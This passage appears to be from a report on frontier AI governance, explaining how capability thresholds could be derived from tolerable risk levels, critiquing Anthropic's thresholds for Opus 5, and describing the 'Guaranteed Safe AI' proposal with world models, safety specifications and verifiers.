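### Deriving a capability limit from a tolerable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of threshold for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. A risk threshold is a probabilistic safety target. They consider risk thresholds better founded, but harder to apply because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

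Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by at most 0.1 percentage points. If 50 criminal groups would each make one attempt a year with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 50,000. With 10 groups the limit is 1 in 10,000, and with 250 it is 1 in 250,000. The capability limit depends on a guess about how many groups would try, as well as on the regulator's decision.

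Testers could not measure such a small effect directly. By the 3/n bound, ruling out a success rate of 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 realistic attempts without a success. They would instead have to choose an easier test and argue that a model that fails it is very unlikely to give attackers that much help. The risk threshold is still useful because it lets other people question each step of that argument.

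Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the best claim to set risk thresholds, since the public bears much of the harm. So far, developers have mostly adopted the other part of the proposal, capability thresholds. The EU Code's tiers rest mainly on capabilities, and so do Anthropic's thresholds. In the Opus 5 card, for example, models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they cause a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling. The card does not derive these figures from an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

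The missing link between thresholds and acceptable risk matters when a company changes a threshold. Anthropic's August report includes revised thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. A better understanding of the danger can justify such a change, but a company may also have an interest in moving a limit that its next model would cross. If Anthropic had stated an acceptable level of risk beforehand, readers could check whether the new thresholds kept to it.

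### Quantitative safety guarantees

A more ambitious proposal would replace estimates with proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

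For an AI that controls a chemical reactor, the world model could contain the equations for heat and pressure, and the specification could require the temperature to stay below a limit. The verifier might then prove that the chance that the temperature will exceed that limit in a year is below one in a million. Unlike a test, the proof could cover every situation in the world model, including ones nobody has thought to try.

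As with any proof of correctness, the guarantee depends on how accurately the formal description represents the system. If the equations omit a catalyst that affects the reaction, the reactor can still explode even though the proof is valid.

The difficulty grows as the AI's task becomes broader. Engineers have good equations for heat and pressure, but nobody has comparable ones for what happens when a model gives advice to millions of people. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that we cannot get strong guarantees about the physical world because we can neither model it nor measure its starting conditions precisely enough. Dalrymple and his co-authors accept that a world model may be imperfect. They suggest that the model include uncertainty about its own accuracy and that people inspect and test it separately from the AI. This would be an advantage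 over a system card because the assumptions would be explicit enough for others to challenge.

ARIA, a British public research agency, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop these ideas. The approach is most plausible for narrow jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and can define failure exactly. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, cover general-purpose models that have no such fixed setting, and their ratings are based on tests, monitoring and judgement.
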